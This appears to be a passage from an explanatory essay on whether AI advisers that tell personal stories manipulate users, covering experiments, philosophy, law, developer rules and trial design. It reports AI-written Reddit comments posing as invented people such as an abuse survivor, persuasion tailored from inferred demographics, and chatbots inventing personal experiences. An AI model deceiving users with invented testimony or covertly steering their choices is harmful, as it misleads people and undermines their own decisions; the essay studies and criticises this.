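If information moderated people's choices, a chatbot that tells stories might moderate them less. The nurse at least learns about the costs of retraining from the argument for it, whereas Ruth's story gives someone who already wants to teach little reason to hesitate. This is a guess, because the researchers varied how sycophantic the model was but not whether it told stories.

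### Acting as if a prediction were true

An AI's scenario of someone's life in ten years can read like a forecast, especially if they think the AI knows them well. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) studied whether people change their choices merely because they believe an AI has predicted them. They ran four studies with 1,305 people, mostly using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory.

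A player can take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI predicted that the player would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. The player doesn't know the prediction, but the contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking Box B alone. A player who takes only Box B gives up a guaranteed dollar, apparently treating the choice as a sign of what the AI predicted.

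In the first study, 41% of people took only Box B when they falsely believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, 42% to 45% took only Box B when they held the same false belief, compared with 15% with a random device.

Taking only Box B can make sense for someone who treats their choice as evidence of what was predicted and trusts the prediction enough. If *p* is the chance that the prediction is right, Box B alone then pays 3*p* dollars on average. Both boxes pay 1 dollar if the prediction is right and 4 if it is wrong, or 4 − 3*p* on average. Box B alone is better only when *p* is above two thirds. In the second study, people put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, slightly below that threshold. Those who took one box and those who took both also had similar views of its accuracy, so trust in the AI can't be the whole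 explanation.

The third study asked people to imagine more realistic choices about a job interview, a phone data coupon and a freelance task. They gave up the certain benefit in 27% of cases when an AI had predicted their choice, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had. Human predictions had at least as much influence as AI predictions. In the fourth study, the AI predicted "both boxes" five times in a row for some participants. Even after seeing many of these predictions fail, 31% still took only Box B in the last round.

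The researchers conclude that faith in prediction can narrow the futures people consider, but they measured only which option people chose. The AI kept its prediction hidden until after the choice, whereas the nurse's scenario describes her future openly, and she isn't paid for matching it. She might still give it too much weight if she believes the chatbot can tell which life she will choose. Nobody has tested whether a vivid scenario produces that belief.

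### Five days of personalised advice

Studying how people respond to an adviser that remembers them takes more than one conversation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile based on a long survey.

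In every group, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, found it more competent and became more willing to follow its advice. Personalisation did not make them feel any closer to it or accept more impossible suggestions in a task designed to detect over-reliance.

On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to follow the advice than people with the ordinary chatbot, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that advice that seems too personal from an unfamiliar source may provoke reactance, or resentment at being steered. But the memory-based chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on that day, and the researchers acknowledge that differences in the chatbots' instructions may explain the result. By the fifth day, the survey group had made up about half of the difference, while the memory group had not reliably caught up.

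After the trial, people in the ordinary and memory groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, but people in the survey group did not. If regular AI advice has this effect, it could affect life choices, because a friend who teaches, for example, could tell the nurse what Ruth's story leaves out. However, every group talked to an AI, so the drop could also have come from spending five days thinking about difficult relationships.

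### Why people follow advice in one study and ignore it in another

AI advice seems to have had a strong effect in the British trial and none in the donation experiment. Several differences between the studies could explain this contrast.

| Study | What people decided | What the researchers measured | Use of stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | How to handle a problem of their own | Whether people said they followed the advice | Neither varied nor counted |
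| Soh and colleagues | Their career plans | Answers to questionnaires | Everyone imagined a future self |
| Maier and colleagues | How to divide a possible £97 | The amount they chose to give | Not varied |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic and social tasks | Choices, some affecting their pay | Not varied |
| Naito and Shirado | Whether to give up a certain benefit | Choices, some of them imaginary | The third study used the same short scenarios in every group |
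| Akbulut and colleagues | How to handle relationships | Stated willingness to follow advice | Counted users' personal disclosures, but did not vary the chatbot's stories |

The difference in what the researchers measured may matter most. If an adviser mostly endorses people's plans, a very high share of them can report following its advice even though it changed almost nothing they did. If the donation experiment had asked people whether they followed the AI's advice, many might truthfully have said yes, because the AI had approved of what they already meant to do. The British trial didn't record people's plans before the conversation, so its results can't show whether the advice changed those plans or confirmed them.

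The tasks differ too. Most people already know roughly how much they want to give to charity, and an adviser can't tell them much that would change the amount. But someone with a problem at work may not know what to do next, so a suggestion such as asking about a day clinic can give her an option she hadn't considered. The future-self avatars had some of their clearest effects when they introduced a new option, though they only affected a choice made on a screen.

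Higher stakes could make people more or less likely to follow advice. The nurse has more reason to check advice about her career than advice about a lottery prize, but she also has more reason to seek help and act on it. Many of the suggestions in the British trial were probably small steps, such as speaking to a manager, which someone can take within three weeks. Leaving a profession takes much longer, so the reported rate for career advice is weak evidence of how many people would resign because a chatbot recommended it.

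### No trial has compared stories with arguments

No known trial has randomly assigned people to get life advice from an AI as either stories or arguments and then recorded what they did. The chatbots in these studies may have told some stories, since the published instructions for the British trial neither called for them nor prohibited them. But counting the stories in that trial's transcripts would not show their effect, because people who talk about their lives in detail may both get more stories and follow more advice.

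In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), people in South Korea chose a retirement portfolio from eleven pension products, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their choice. The researchers varied whether the recommendation was cautious or risky and whether a written explanation came with it. This design can separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the recommendation, but it doesn't test the effect of a story, because an explanation of a portfolio is an argument.

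A trial in Kenya has a similar design and a much longer follow-up. According to its registration, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (2026), the trial has assigned about 4,000 young jobseekers to guidance from an AI, a human mentor, both or neither. For half of those who receive AI guidance, the AI stops after recommending jobs and career paths. For the other half, it continues with a conversation that helps them plan and encourages them to act. The recommendation and factual claims stay the same, so any difference between these two groups should come from the extra conversation.

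The trial will measure employment, earnings and how well people's jobs match their preferences six to nine months later, so its main results should arrive in 2027. It is large enough to detect a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations between the two kinds of AI guidance. Its extra conversation is planning and encouragement rather than stories, but a trial of stories could use the same method by giving both groups the same facts and only one group a story.

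## When a story in advice is manipulative, and what the rules say

The people who build chatbots can't wait for a trial of stories before deciding whether their models may use one to advise someone. There is a short argument that they may not, even if the story is true and the adviser means well:

1. A story moves people by a route they do not examine.
2. To influence people by such a route is to manipulate them.
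3. An adviser must not manipulate.

It follows that an adviser must not use stories to influence a decision. This would rule out Ruth's story, but it would also stop a human careers adviser from talking about a client who retrained at 40. At least one of the premises is therefore probably too strong.

### Do people examine how a story moves them?

There is some evidence that people don't judge stories critically. In Green and Brock's experiment with a murder story, the more absorbed readers marked fewer than half as many false notes as the less absorbed readers. Shaffer, Brodney and colleagues (2021), in *Do Personal Stories Make Patient Decision Aids More Effective?*, describe two further results that should worry an adviser. People gave stories about vaccination the same weight whether they came from an anti-vaccination website or a neutral news site. And when a message contained both stories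 and statistics, the stories could lead people to ignore the statistics.

But people examine some stories closely. Most viewers of *The X-Files* did not adopt its conspiracy theory, and the nurse would notice at once if the chatbot described a ward wrongly.

Figures can also influence people in ways they don't examine. Patients seem more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of people survive it than when they hear that 10% die, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). In its argument, the chatbot told the nurse that 70 in 100 retrained nurses are still teaching after five years. It could have told her instead that 30 in 100 have left, and she probably wouldn't have noticed the choice of wording. If unexamined influence were enough to rule out a message, the chatbot could hardly give her the statistic either.

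Some philosophers reply that an adviser has to choose some wording, so the choice can't be manipulation. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a passenger on a crowded train, who is bound to bump into people but isn't excused for shoving a rival off the train to make him late for a job interview. A chatbot likewise has to mention some case or figure first, but it can still choose one in order to steer the nurse.

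### What makes an influence manipulative

The claim that unexamined influence is manipulation comes from definitions in which manipulators bypass a person's reason. Read literally, these definitions cover almost nothing, because only something like hypnosis, or subliminal advertising as people imagine it, would bypass deliberation altogether. A looser reading covers too much, including things few people would call manipulation, such as a graphic film about texting while driving that may contain no new information, or dressing up for a job interview to make an impression that one day's clothes can't justify.

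Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum offer a narrower definition in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They describe online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, meaning the person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it.

By this definition, the problem is what the nurse can't see, not the story form. She can see that she is reading a story and that it makes teaching look attractive. She can't see that the model could have written an equally convincing story in which the move to teaching fails, or whether a training college pays for the service. She also can't see whether the chatbot timed the story for when she was easiest to sway. *Online Manipulation* (2019) cites a report that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers when they felt worthless or insecure. A nurse who writes to a chatbot after a run of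 night shifts gives it the same kind of information about her mood.

Manipulation doesn't have to be covert, though. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim, but many people would still call the nagging manipulative.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes manipulation as an attempt to make a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. In 2025 he widened the account to cover inducing any mistake, including giving in to pressure against one's own better judgement.

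On Noggle's view, a story that makes teaching exactly as attractive to the nurse as the facts warrant isn't manipulative, even if she doesn't examine it, but one that has her thinking about one boy's question and forgetting the drop in pay may well be. This can happen while she is still reasoning. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to reason rather than bypass it. For example, the nurse might think "a ward nurse managed it, so I could", which is a sensible inference from a premise the chatbot made up.

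So the second step of the argument fails as it stands. People aren't necessarily making a mistake when they are moved by something they haven't examined, and careful examination of a message doesn't always keep them from being deceived.

Noggle's account is hard to apply to a machine adviser because it describes someone who is trying to lead a person astray, and it is unclear whether a language model tries to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tests different messages and keeps whichever ones raise sales. The algorithm might settle on tactics that people would call manipulative in a human salesman, even though nobody chose them for being manipulative. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation doesn't require intention, while others conclude that machines only do something similar to manipulation.

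Michael Klenk's definition of manipulation suits chatbots best. He defines it as influencing people without regard to whether the method shows them real reasons to do what is suggested. Suppose a company trains its model on whether users like its answers and never checks whether the stories in those answers are representative. The company is careless in Klenk's sense, regardless of what, if anything, the model intends, and an outsider could establish this from the company's records.

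### May an adviser ever manipulate?

Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. An interrogator may manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A friend may manipulate a woman into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner, although helping her do so honestly would have been better. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because people use mild forms of it all the time to put each other at ease. Sarah Buss points out that it usually leaves the choice to the person being manipulated, and that courtship would be difficult without it.

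These arguments do little to justify manipulation by a careers chatbot. No lives depend on the nurse's answer, and she hasn't yet made a decision for the chatbot to protect. Patricia Greenspan thinks wrongful manipulation breaks the terms of the relationship between two people. Here the terms are fairly clear, because the nurse asked for help with her own decision. People are also easier to mislead when they think they are getting objective advice. An adviser who believes teaching would suit her can tell her so and explain why. So there is still at least a strong presumption against manipulation by advisers.

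The argument still supports judging a particular story by whether it is likely to lead the person into a mistake about her choice, and whether the adviser took reasonable care to prevent that.

### What a life is like

Before applying that test, we should ask what people would lose if advisers told no stories. The philosopher L. A. Paul has given the best-known account of what statistics leave out. Her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way. One of her examples is eating durian, a fruit with a powerful smell. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Transformative Experience* explains that other people's reports, such as that durian smells of dead rats or that everyone either loves or despises it, don't tell you how it tastes or whether you would like it. Some experiences, such as becoming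 a parent, also change what a person cares about.

Paul (2019) combines the two in an imaginary invitation to become a vampire. You can learn everything a human can know about being a vampire and still not know what it is like, which is what you most need to know.

This is a problem for the usual theory of rational choice, in which a person multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value to her and adds up the results. A base rate gives the nurse the probability that she will still be teaching in five years, but not the value of those years to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* traces part of this idea to Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who argued in 2006 that rationality doesn't govern big decisions because they tend to change the person who makes them.

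Ruth's story is testimony, even though an account of a school day might seem to supply the missing value. If a friend's description can't convey what durian tastes like or what parenthood is like, Ruth's story can't convey what teaching is like, and it may also leave the nurse feeling that she knows. Ruth's satisfaction is hard to interpret too. If teaching changed what Ruth cares about, she judges her choice by preferences that the nurse doesn't have yet.

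Becoming a teacher is probably less of a leap than becoming a vampire. The nurse was a pupil for years, and she has explained injections to frightened children. The philosopher Amy Kind argues that people can often imagine an unfamiliar experience by combining familiar ones. A good story could help the nurse see what to combine, though a day in a real school would do this better. For instance, the story could help her picture explaining an injection to 30 children at once, five times a day.

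One can also defend the use of figures against Paul's argument. Even if the nurse can't imagine how she would value teaching, she can find out how other former nurses value it. In the invented statistics, six in ten of those who stay are happier than before, which is evidence about her own prospects. Paul objects that a person who decides this way replaces her own view of her future with data about strangers. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, reviews the many discussions of Paul's book, and philosophers have not settled the matter.

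Shaffer and colleagues cite experiments in which stories about what an illness or treatment is like reduced people's errors in predicting their own feelings. In one of them, stories aimed at a particular error helped, while stories chosen to be representative did not, so the most typical story isn't always the most useful. If the nurse overestimates how happy better sleep would make her, she may need to hear from a teacher who sleeps well and is still dissatisfied.

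Some career counsellors avoid most of these problems by having the client tell the stories. In the American psychologist Mark Savickas's method, the counsellor asks whom the client admired as a child, which magazines or programmes she follows, what happens in her favourite book or film, and what she remembers from early childhood. Together they look for a theme that connects these answers to her next step. Unlike the nurse with Ruth's story, the client knows whether the events happened. She could still be steered if the counsellor, or a chatbot using the same method, chose a self-serving theme and told her she had been a teacher all along. Her memories also contain no base rates, so she would need to get those elsewhere.

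### Six hard cases

**A true but unrepresentative success.** Suppose that Ruth exists and every word about her is true. The chatbot picked her because her story is moving, and it doesn't mention that only 42 in 100 retrained nurses are both still teaching and happier. The story is manipulative because it is likely to give the nurse a false belief about her chances, which the chatbot could easily have prevented. Adding the base rate would mostly answer the objection, although people in the experiment on school-leavers were influenced by a story even when they knew it was atypical. The chatbot would do better to add the story of a second nurse who went back to the ward.

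The chatbot could also make Ruth a composite of several real nurses, much as researchers in the school-zone project combined parents' comments under one narrator. This can protect people's privacy, and it does no harm if the chatbot discloses it and the result is typical. But a composite of the best parts of several lives can mislead. If half of retrained nurses find a job close to home, half sleep better, half keep up with their old friends, and these outcomes are unrelated, only one in eight has all three. A composite with all three may describe a life that none of its sources had.

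**Telling an invented case as real** is the clearest form of manipulation, because the nurse believes in a person who doesn't exist and has no easy way to find out. It is deceptive even if the invented Ruth is average, since the nurse will treat her as evidence that someone did it. The chatbot can tell the same story honestly by starting with "Imagine a nurse called Ruth."

When a model giving advice writes "When I changed careers", the statement is false, but whether it deceives anyone depends on the reader. A nurse asking for career advice knows she is talking to a machine and may take the phrase as a clumsy manner of speaking. But if she is tired and glad of the company, she may respond as she would to a colleague. The phrase has no merit in advice, because anything it adds comes from an experience the model never had.

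**A story that the user asked for.** If the nurse asks for a picture of her life at 39, she knows the chatbot will make one up, so the invention isn't hidden from her. But she hasn't agreed to a slanted story, so unless she asked for a happy version, the chatbot should include the marking and the difficult class after lunch. If she did ask for a happy version, writing it isn't manipulation, but citing it later as a reason to apply would be.

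**Stories for one option only.** The chatbot might describe a teacher's day in detail and the ward in one sentence. Even if both descriptions are accurate, the nurse will find teaching easier to picture and may think about little else. Shaffer and colleagues describe an experiment on home birth in which one-sided social media comments shifted people's attitudes, particularly when they included personal stories, while a mixture of views did not. Telling one story for each option is better, but it can still mislead. If nine in ten people are glad they took a path, pairing a happy story with an unhappy one makes the odds look even.

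### The experiment on r/changemyview

Researchers from the University of Zurich tried several of these practices on users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users. In April 2025 the forum's moderators told users that the researchers had been posting AI-written comments there for months (Ho, 2025).

The AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces the moderators' post. The researchers had used multiple accounts, 13 of which were still active, without disclosing that an AI wrote the comments. They checked each comment for harmful content before posting it. For some comments, they first used a second language model to guess the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their history, so they could tailor the reply.

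The accounts also had invented pasts. One posed as a trauma counsellor, one as a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement, and one as a patient who had received poor care abroad. Another described, in the first person, being sexually abused as a boy.

PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reported that the experiment produced more than 1,700 comments, which were three to six times more persuasive than comments by humans. The accounts told stories, argued and tailored their replies, and the reported comparison can't separate the effects of these tactics, so it doesn't show that invented testimonials persuade better than arguments. The moderators raised a similar concern about the design, noting that the researchers had used several models for different parts of the work.

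The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI but defended the experiment. They wrote that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, that the subject matters greatly to society, and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The moderators answered that users had agreed to debate with people, not to take part in research. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. They also objected that the ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, but that the researchers then switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

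A person who asks for counterarguments is not asking for testimony from an invented victim. If a poster changes their mind about sexual violence because a survivor disagrees with them, the survivor's existence is part of the evidence. The readers also did not know they were dealing with an AI, which makes this worse than a chatbot telling the nurse that it once changed careers. It would be wrong on nearly all the accounts of manipulation discussed above, though they differ on much else.

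The university's ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator and promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before future experiments. It said it had no power to prevent publication and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal. The university also stood by its approval of the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and announced formal legal demands, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported. The researchers later decided not to publish.

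### The law in Europe and the United States

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. It bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three further conditions hold. The technique must aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. And that decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

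Suppose the nurse lives in Ireland and a training college's chatbot invents Ruth to recruit her. The technique is deceptive, and financial harm can count, so the fees and a lost year's pay might qualify if a court thought them significant. The hardest part would be showing that she would not have applied without the story. Researchers have so far failed to show that stories in AI advice change people's decisions in this way. According to the act's preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation, and the college need not have intended the harm.

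A related rule bans systems from exploiting people because of their age, a disability, or their social or economic situation. It might protect someone in serious debt, but it doesn't list tiredness after night shifts.

Article 50, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The article also provides for marks on generated text that software can detect but readers can't see. Publishers must disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This rule doesn't cover a private answer to a nurse. So Article 50 would have mattered on r/changemyview, where readers took the accounts for people, but it adds nothing for someone who opened the chatbot herself. It doesn't require the chatbot to tell her that Ruth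 is invented or how it chose the case, and she couldn't learn either from a label saying that an AI wrote the answer.

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule on reviews and testimonials has been in force since 21 October 2024. It forbids businesses from creating or selling testimonials that misrepresent whether the person exists, whether they used the product or what their experience was. This clearly covers customers invented by an AI. But the rule applies only to advertising and promotion for a product, service or business. A training college that put Ruth's made-up story on its website would break it, while a general chatbot that invented her when answering a question, with nothing to sell, probably would not.

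The commission's older guides on endorsements cover success stories that are true but unrepresentative. An advertiser who features a customer with unusually good results should state clearly what results people can generally expect, which is in effect the base rate. A note that "results may vary" is not enough. The guides explain how the commission interprets the general law on deceptive advertising, so they too apply only to advertisers.

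The nurse pays her course fees in pounds, so she is presumably in Britain, where in practice neither set of rules would usually protect her. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake consumer reviews since April 2025, but this ban also concerns traders and products.

### What developers ask of their own models

The companies' own documents cover more than the law does, because they apply to ordinary conversations. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI commits to not allowing them to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. In a post about an earlier version, OpenAI said that models should help people make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". The 2025 text also tells models not to mislead users, whether by making false statements or by withholding facts that would change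 their understanding. Role-play that the user has requested is an exception.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision on 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should treat false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". None of the listed changes concerns invented people or personal stories.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models is more explicit about persuasion. Claude may try to change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. This is close to Noggle's idea that an emotion should suit the situation. The constitution forbids creating false impressions, whether through false statements or selective emphasis. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling people how it was influencing them, the constitution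 treats that as a warning sign. These honesty rules cover sincere statements, but not a story or role that both sides understand to be a performance.

Under either document, a chatbot may write the scenario the nurse asked for, but it may not present an invented Ruth as a real person. If it says "When I changed careers", that is a false statement unless the nurse has asked it to play a part. Telling a true but unrepresentative success story is also a breach if the chatbot leaves out the odds to make teaching look better.

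Nobody outside the companies can enforce these documents the way a regulator enforces a law. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the Model Spec is partly a target, not a claim that its models already follow it perfectly. Models also do what their operators ask. In the experiments on political persuasion, for example, they invented conversations with people online because researchers had asked for personal stories.

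### What medicine has worked out about stories

The most detailed rules on stories in advice come from medicine. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that help people choose between reasonable treatments without recommending one. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) set out what a good decision aid contains.

*Developing a quality criteria framework for patient decision aids* reports that participants in the original vote on standards for these aids kept 74 of 83 proposed criteria but only two of the five on patient stories, the lowest share for any topic. The resulting checklist, the IPDAS Collaboration's *IPDAS 2005* (2005), does not require stories. A decision aid that uses them should show a range of positive and negative experiences, state that the patients gave informed consent, and report whether they had a financial or other reason for telling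 their story.

Invented testimonials can't meet these conditions because there is no real patient to give consent. A single success story doesn't meet them either, even if it is true.

The review by Shaffer and colleagues examined whether stories should become a required part of decision aids. It found 170 new articles, but only 44 concerned decision aids or patients' decisions, and most did not measure the outcomes a decision aid is meant to improve. An earlier review compared seven computer-based aids that included patient stories with 11 that did not. The stories did not increase people's knowledge, and people felt more conflicted about their decision afterwards. In other studies, stories improved knowledge or encouraged people to get screened, though more screening is not always a better decision. Stories could also do harm, as when people who read a news story about a woman's severe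 allergic reaction to an over-the-counter medicine used less of it over the next two weeks.

Shaffer and colleagues disagreed among themselves about the value of stories but agreed not to require them. They suggested asking which kind of story suits which decision. A process story describes how someone decided, an experience story describes what a condition or treatment is like, and an outcome story describes how things turned out. In an experiment with a decision aid for early breast cancer, process stories led people to spend more time looking for information, and experience stories made them feel more confident and better informed. Outcome stories written to persuade are the least suitable when the options are about equally good.

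Ruth's story contains all three. She applied within a week of sitting in the car park, had a hard first winter and a good moment with a pupil, and has never wanted to go back. A careers chatbot that followed the advice from medicine would keep her accounts of the winter and the pupil, say more about how she weighed the decision, and replace the ending with statistics on outcomes. Nobody has tested whether this works for careers, and people can feel better informed without being so.

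*Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)* (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current standards, published in June after a vote by 202 people from 26 countries. There are now seven criteria that define a decision aid, ten that are essential for reducing bias and 54 that are desirable. *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)* (Stacey, Volk and colleagues, 2025) lists all 71. None mentions personal stories, but some still apply to them. An aid must include the option of changing nothing where that is relevant, present the good and bad features of each option in a balanced way, and report who paid for the aid. It must also either ask people what matters most to them or describe what living with the consequences is like, and a story is one way to describe that.

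### Which rules cover which cases

| Case | EU AI Act, Article 5 | US rule on testimonials (advertising only) | OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents | IPDAS (health decisions only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but unrepresentative success | Only if deceptive and significantly harmful | No, but the endorsement guides ask for typical results | Forbidden if the selection misleads | Fails the 2005 condition on range |
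| Composite | Only if deceptive and significantly harmful | Probably, if an advertiser presents it as one real customer | Forbidden if told as one real person | Needs the consent of the patients behind it |
| Invented case told as real | Yes, if significantly harmful | Yes | Forbidden | Can't meet the condition on consent |
| "When I changed careers" | Yes, if it deceives and does significant harm | Yes, if it promotes a product | Forbidden outside role-play | Not addressed |
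| Story the user asked for | Hardly ever | No | Allowed | Balance still required |
| Stories for one option only | Only if manipulative and significantly harmful | No | Forbidden if meant to steer | Fails the requirement of balance |

(The entries for individual cases are readings of the texts, since none of the rules mentions these cases by name.)

The nurse is least protected against a success story that is true but unrepresentative. If a general chatbot with nothing to sell tells her about a real nurse who loves teaching, and leaves out the other 58 in 100, it breaks no advertising rule, and she would struggle to prove the harm that Article 5 requires. The story would breach the medical standards, but those don't apply to careers and are voluntary even in medicine. The only remaining rules are in the developers' own documents, and she can't tell from a single conversation whether the model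 has followed them.

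## How to test an AI adviser that tells stories

The nurse can't tell from one conversation whether a chatbot chooses its stories fairly or whether they help her decide well. A researcher can investigate both questions by reading many conversations and randomly varying what the chatbot writes, but must first decide what would count as a good result.

### Following good advice and refusing bad advice

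A good measure of an adviser's success is discrimination, which is how much more often people follow its good advice than its bad advice. Most experiments on persuasion instead measure how far a message moves people, which is a poor measure for an adviser because moving people further does harm when the advice is bad. Discrimination also differs from reliance, which is how often people follow advice of either kind.

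In this invented example, a chatbot gives good advice half the time and bad advice half the time, either as an argument or as a story:

| | Argument | Story |
|---|---|---|
| People who follow good advice | 70% | 80% |
| People who follow bad advice | 30% | 45% |
| Reliance | 50% | 62.5% |
| Discrimination | 40 points | 35 points |
| People who make the right choice | 70% | 67.5% |

Stories increase the uptake of bad advice more than the uptake of good advice, so people get worse at telling the two apart and fewer choose well. A company that counted only how many users took the advice would still prefer stories, because they raise the total. Marusich and colleagues found a similar pattern with prose explanations, which led people to follow an AI's predictions more often, both right and wrong.

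The overall result also depends on how much of the advice is good. With these figures, stories would lead to more right choices if over 60% of the advice were good. If following bad advice did twice as much harm as rejecting good advice, the threshold would be 75%. Discrimination is still worth measuring separately, because a user rarely knows how reliable her adviser is and has to spot bad suggestions herself.

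It is harder to judge whether the advice was good, because nobody knows whether the nurse should become a teacher. Researchers could invent a nurse for whom one option is clearly worse, for instance because she has two months' savings and can't take a pay cut, and ask people to choose for her. That gives them a right answer, but the participants have nothing at stake. Giving real people bad career advice to see whether they take it would be unethical.

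In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured an AI agent's influence with a test that doesn't require a right answer. They asked 50 professional analysts to study data with the agent and make a policy recommendation. The work included four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

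A careers trial could use one coin flip to decide whether the chatbot favours teaching or work at a day clinic, and another to decide whether it tells a story or gives an argument. If people chose the favoured option more often after a story than after an argument, stories would give an arbitrary preference more influence over their choices. Both options would have to be reasonable for the person, which would also make the trial easier to justify.

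### A fair comparison of story and argument

In a fair comparison, the story and the argument recommend the same option, make the same claims and have a similar length. Here are two such answers to the nurse, each about 70 words long:

> Teacher training would suit you better than staying on the ward. The course takes a year and costs £9,000, and a new teacher earns about £3,000 a year less than you do now. A job in a day clinic would also end the night shifts, and you wouldn't need a new qualification. But you've said you want to explain things to people, and teachers do that all day.

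> Imagine a ward nurse called Ruth who wanted to explain things to people. She could have ended her night shifts by moving to a day clinic, which required no new qualification. She chose teacher training instead, which took a year and cost her £9,000. Her first teaching job paid £3,000 a year less than the ward. Now she explains things all day, and I think the same move would suit you better than staying.

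Matching the story to the argument may make the story less absorbing. This version of Ruth's story includes the pay cut and the day clinic but leaves out the car park and the boy's question about the heart. A longer story could include those details, provided that the argument were also lengthened without adding new claims. Researchers could count the claims in each text and use the transportation scale to check that the stories absorb readers.

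Length and speed alone can change the result of a comparison. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than experts such as championship debaters, even when the experts had researched the issues and practised for hours. After further coaching, the experts could match the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

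A test needs more than one story and one argument, however well they match. In 1983 the communication researchers Sally Jackson and Scott Jacobs argued that an experiment with one message of each type can't separate the effect of the type from the peculiarities of the two messages. Ruth's story might persuade more people than the argument does because it is a good story, and a different story might persuade fewer.

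Recruiting more participants does not solve this problem. Suppose the share of readers persuaded varies from story to story with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and varies equally from argument to argument. Even if the two forms work equally well on average, one randomly chosen story and one randomly chosen argument will typically differ by about 7 points (√(5² + 5²) = 7.1). With 20 of each, the typical difference between the averages falls to 1.6 points (7.1 / √20). The analysis also has to treat the messages as a sample, as it does the participants. A language model can write 20 versions quickly, but someone has to check that they make the same claims.

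The trial needs at least four groups: one that receives no advice, one that receives an argument, one that receives a story, and one that receives a story followed by a base rate. The people without advice should face the same kind of decision as everyone else, unlike the British control group that chatted about hobbies. The fourth group would show whether adding a base rate, which neither answer to the nurse above contains, corrects a story's influence. A fifth group could receive the argument with the base rate, to show whether the base rate helps more with an argument or with a story.

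Researchers could hardly justify hiding a known base rate from people who are about to make a real decision. They could use imagined choices to test the groups that don't see the base rate. For real decisions, they could give everyone the base rate and then compare the effects of stories, arguments and no further advice.

### What to measure, and when

| Measure | When | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
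| Preferred option | Before, straight after and a month later | Whether the advice changed the choice or confirmed it |
| Knowledge of the odds | Straight after and a month later | Whether people misjudge how often the choice works out |
| Options considered | Before and straight after | Whether the advice widened or narrowed the choice |
| Decisional conflict | Straight after and a month later | Whether people feel uncertain or poorly informed |
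| Action, such as an application | Six to 12 months later | Whether a changed opinion led to anything |
| Regret | A year or more after acting | How people judge the choice once they have lived with it |

Knowledge of the odds is especially useful to test because it has a right answer even when the choice does not. If the nurse reads about Ruth and guesses that 80 in 100 retrained nurses are still teaching and happier, when the true figure is 42, she has misjudged her chances, whatever she decides.

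Some of the other measures are harder to interpret. A one-sided story could reduce decisional conflict by making the nurse feel sure of a poor choice. Regret is ambiguous too, because someone who has paid £9,000 for a course has a reason to tell herself it was worth it.

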